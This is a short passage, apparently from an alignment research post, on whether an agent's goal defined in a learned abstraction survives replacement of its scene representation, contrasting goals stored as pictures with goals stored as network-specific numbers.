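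These results show that an agent can pursue a goal stated inside a learned abstraction, as long as its way of describing the scene stays the same. To test whether the goal carries over to a new ontology, an experimenter would have to replace that way of describing the scene after setting the goal. Carrying the goal over might be easy when it is a picture, because the new network could process the picture again, much as Hibbard's agent repeats its search. It would be harder if the agent had stored the goal only as numbers in the old network's terms.
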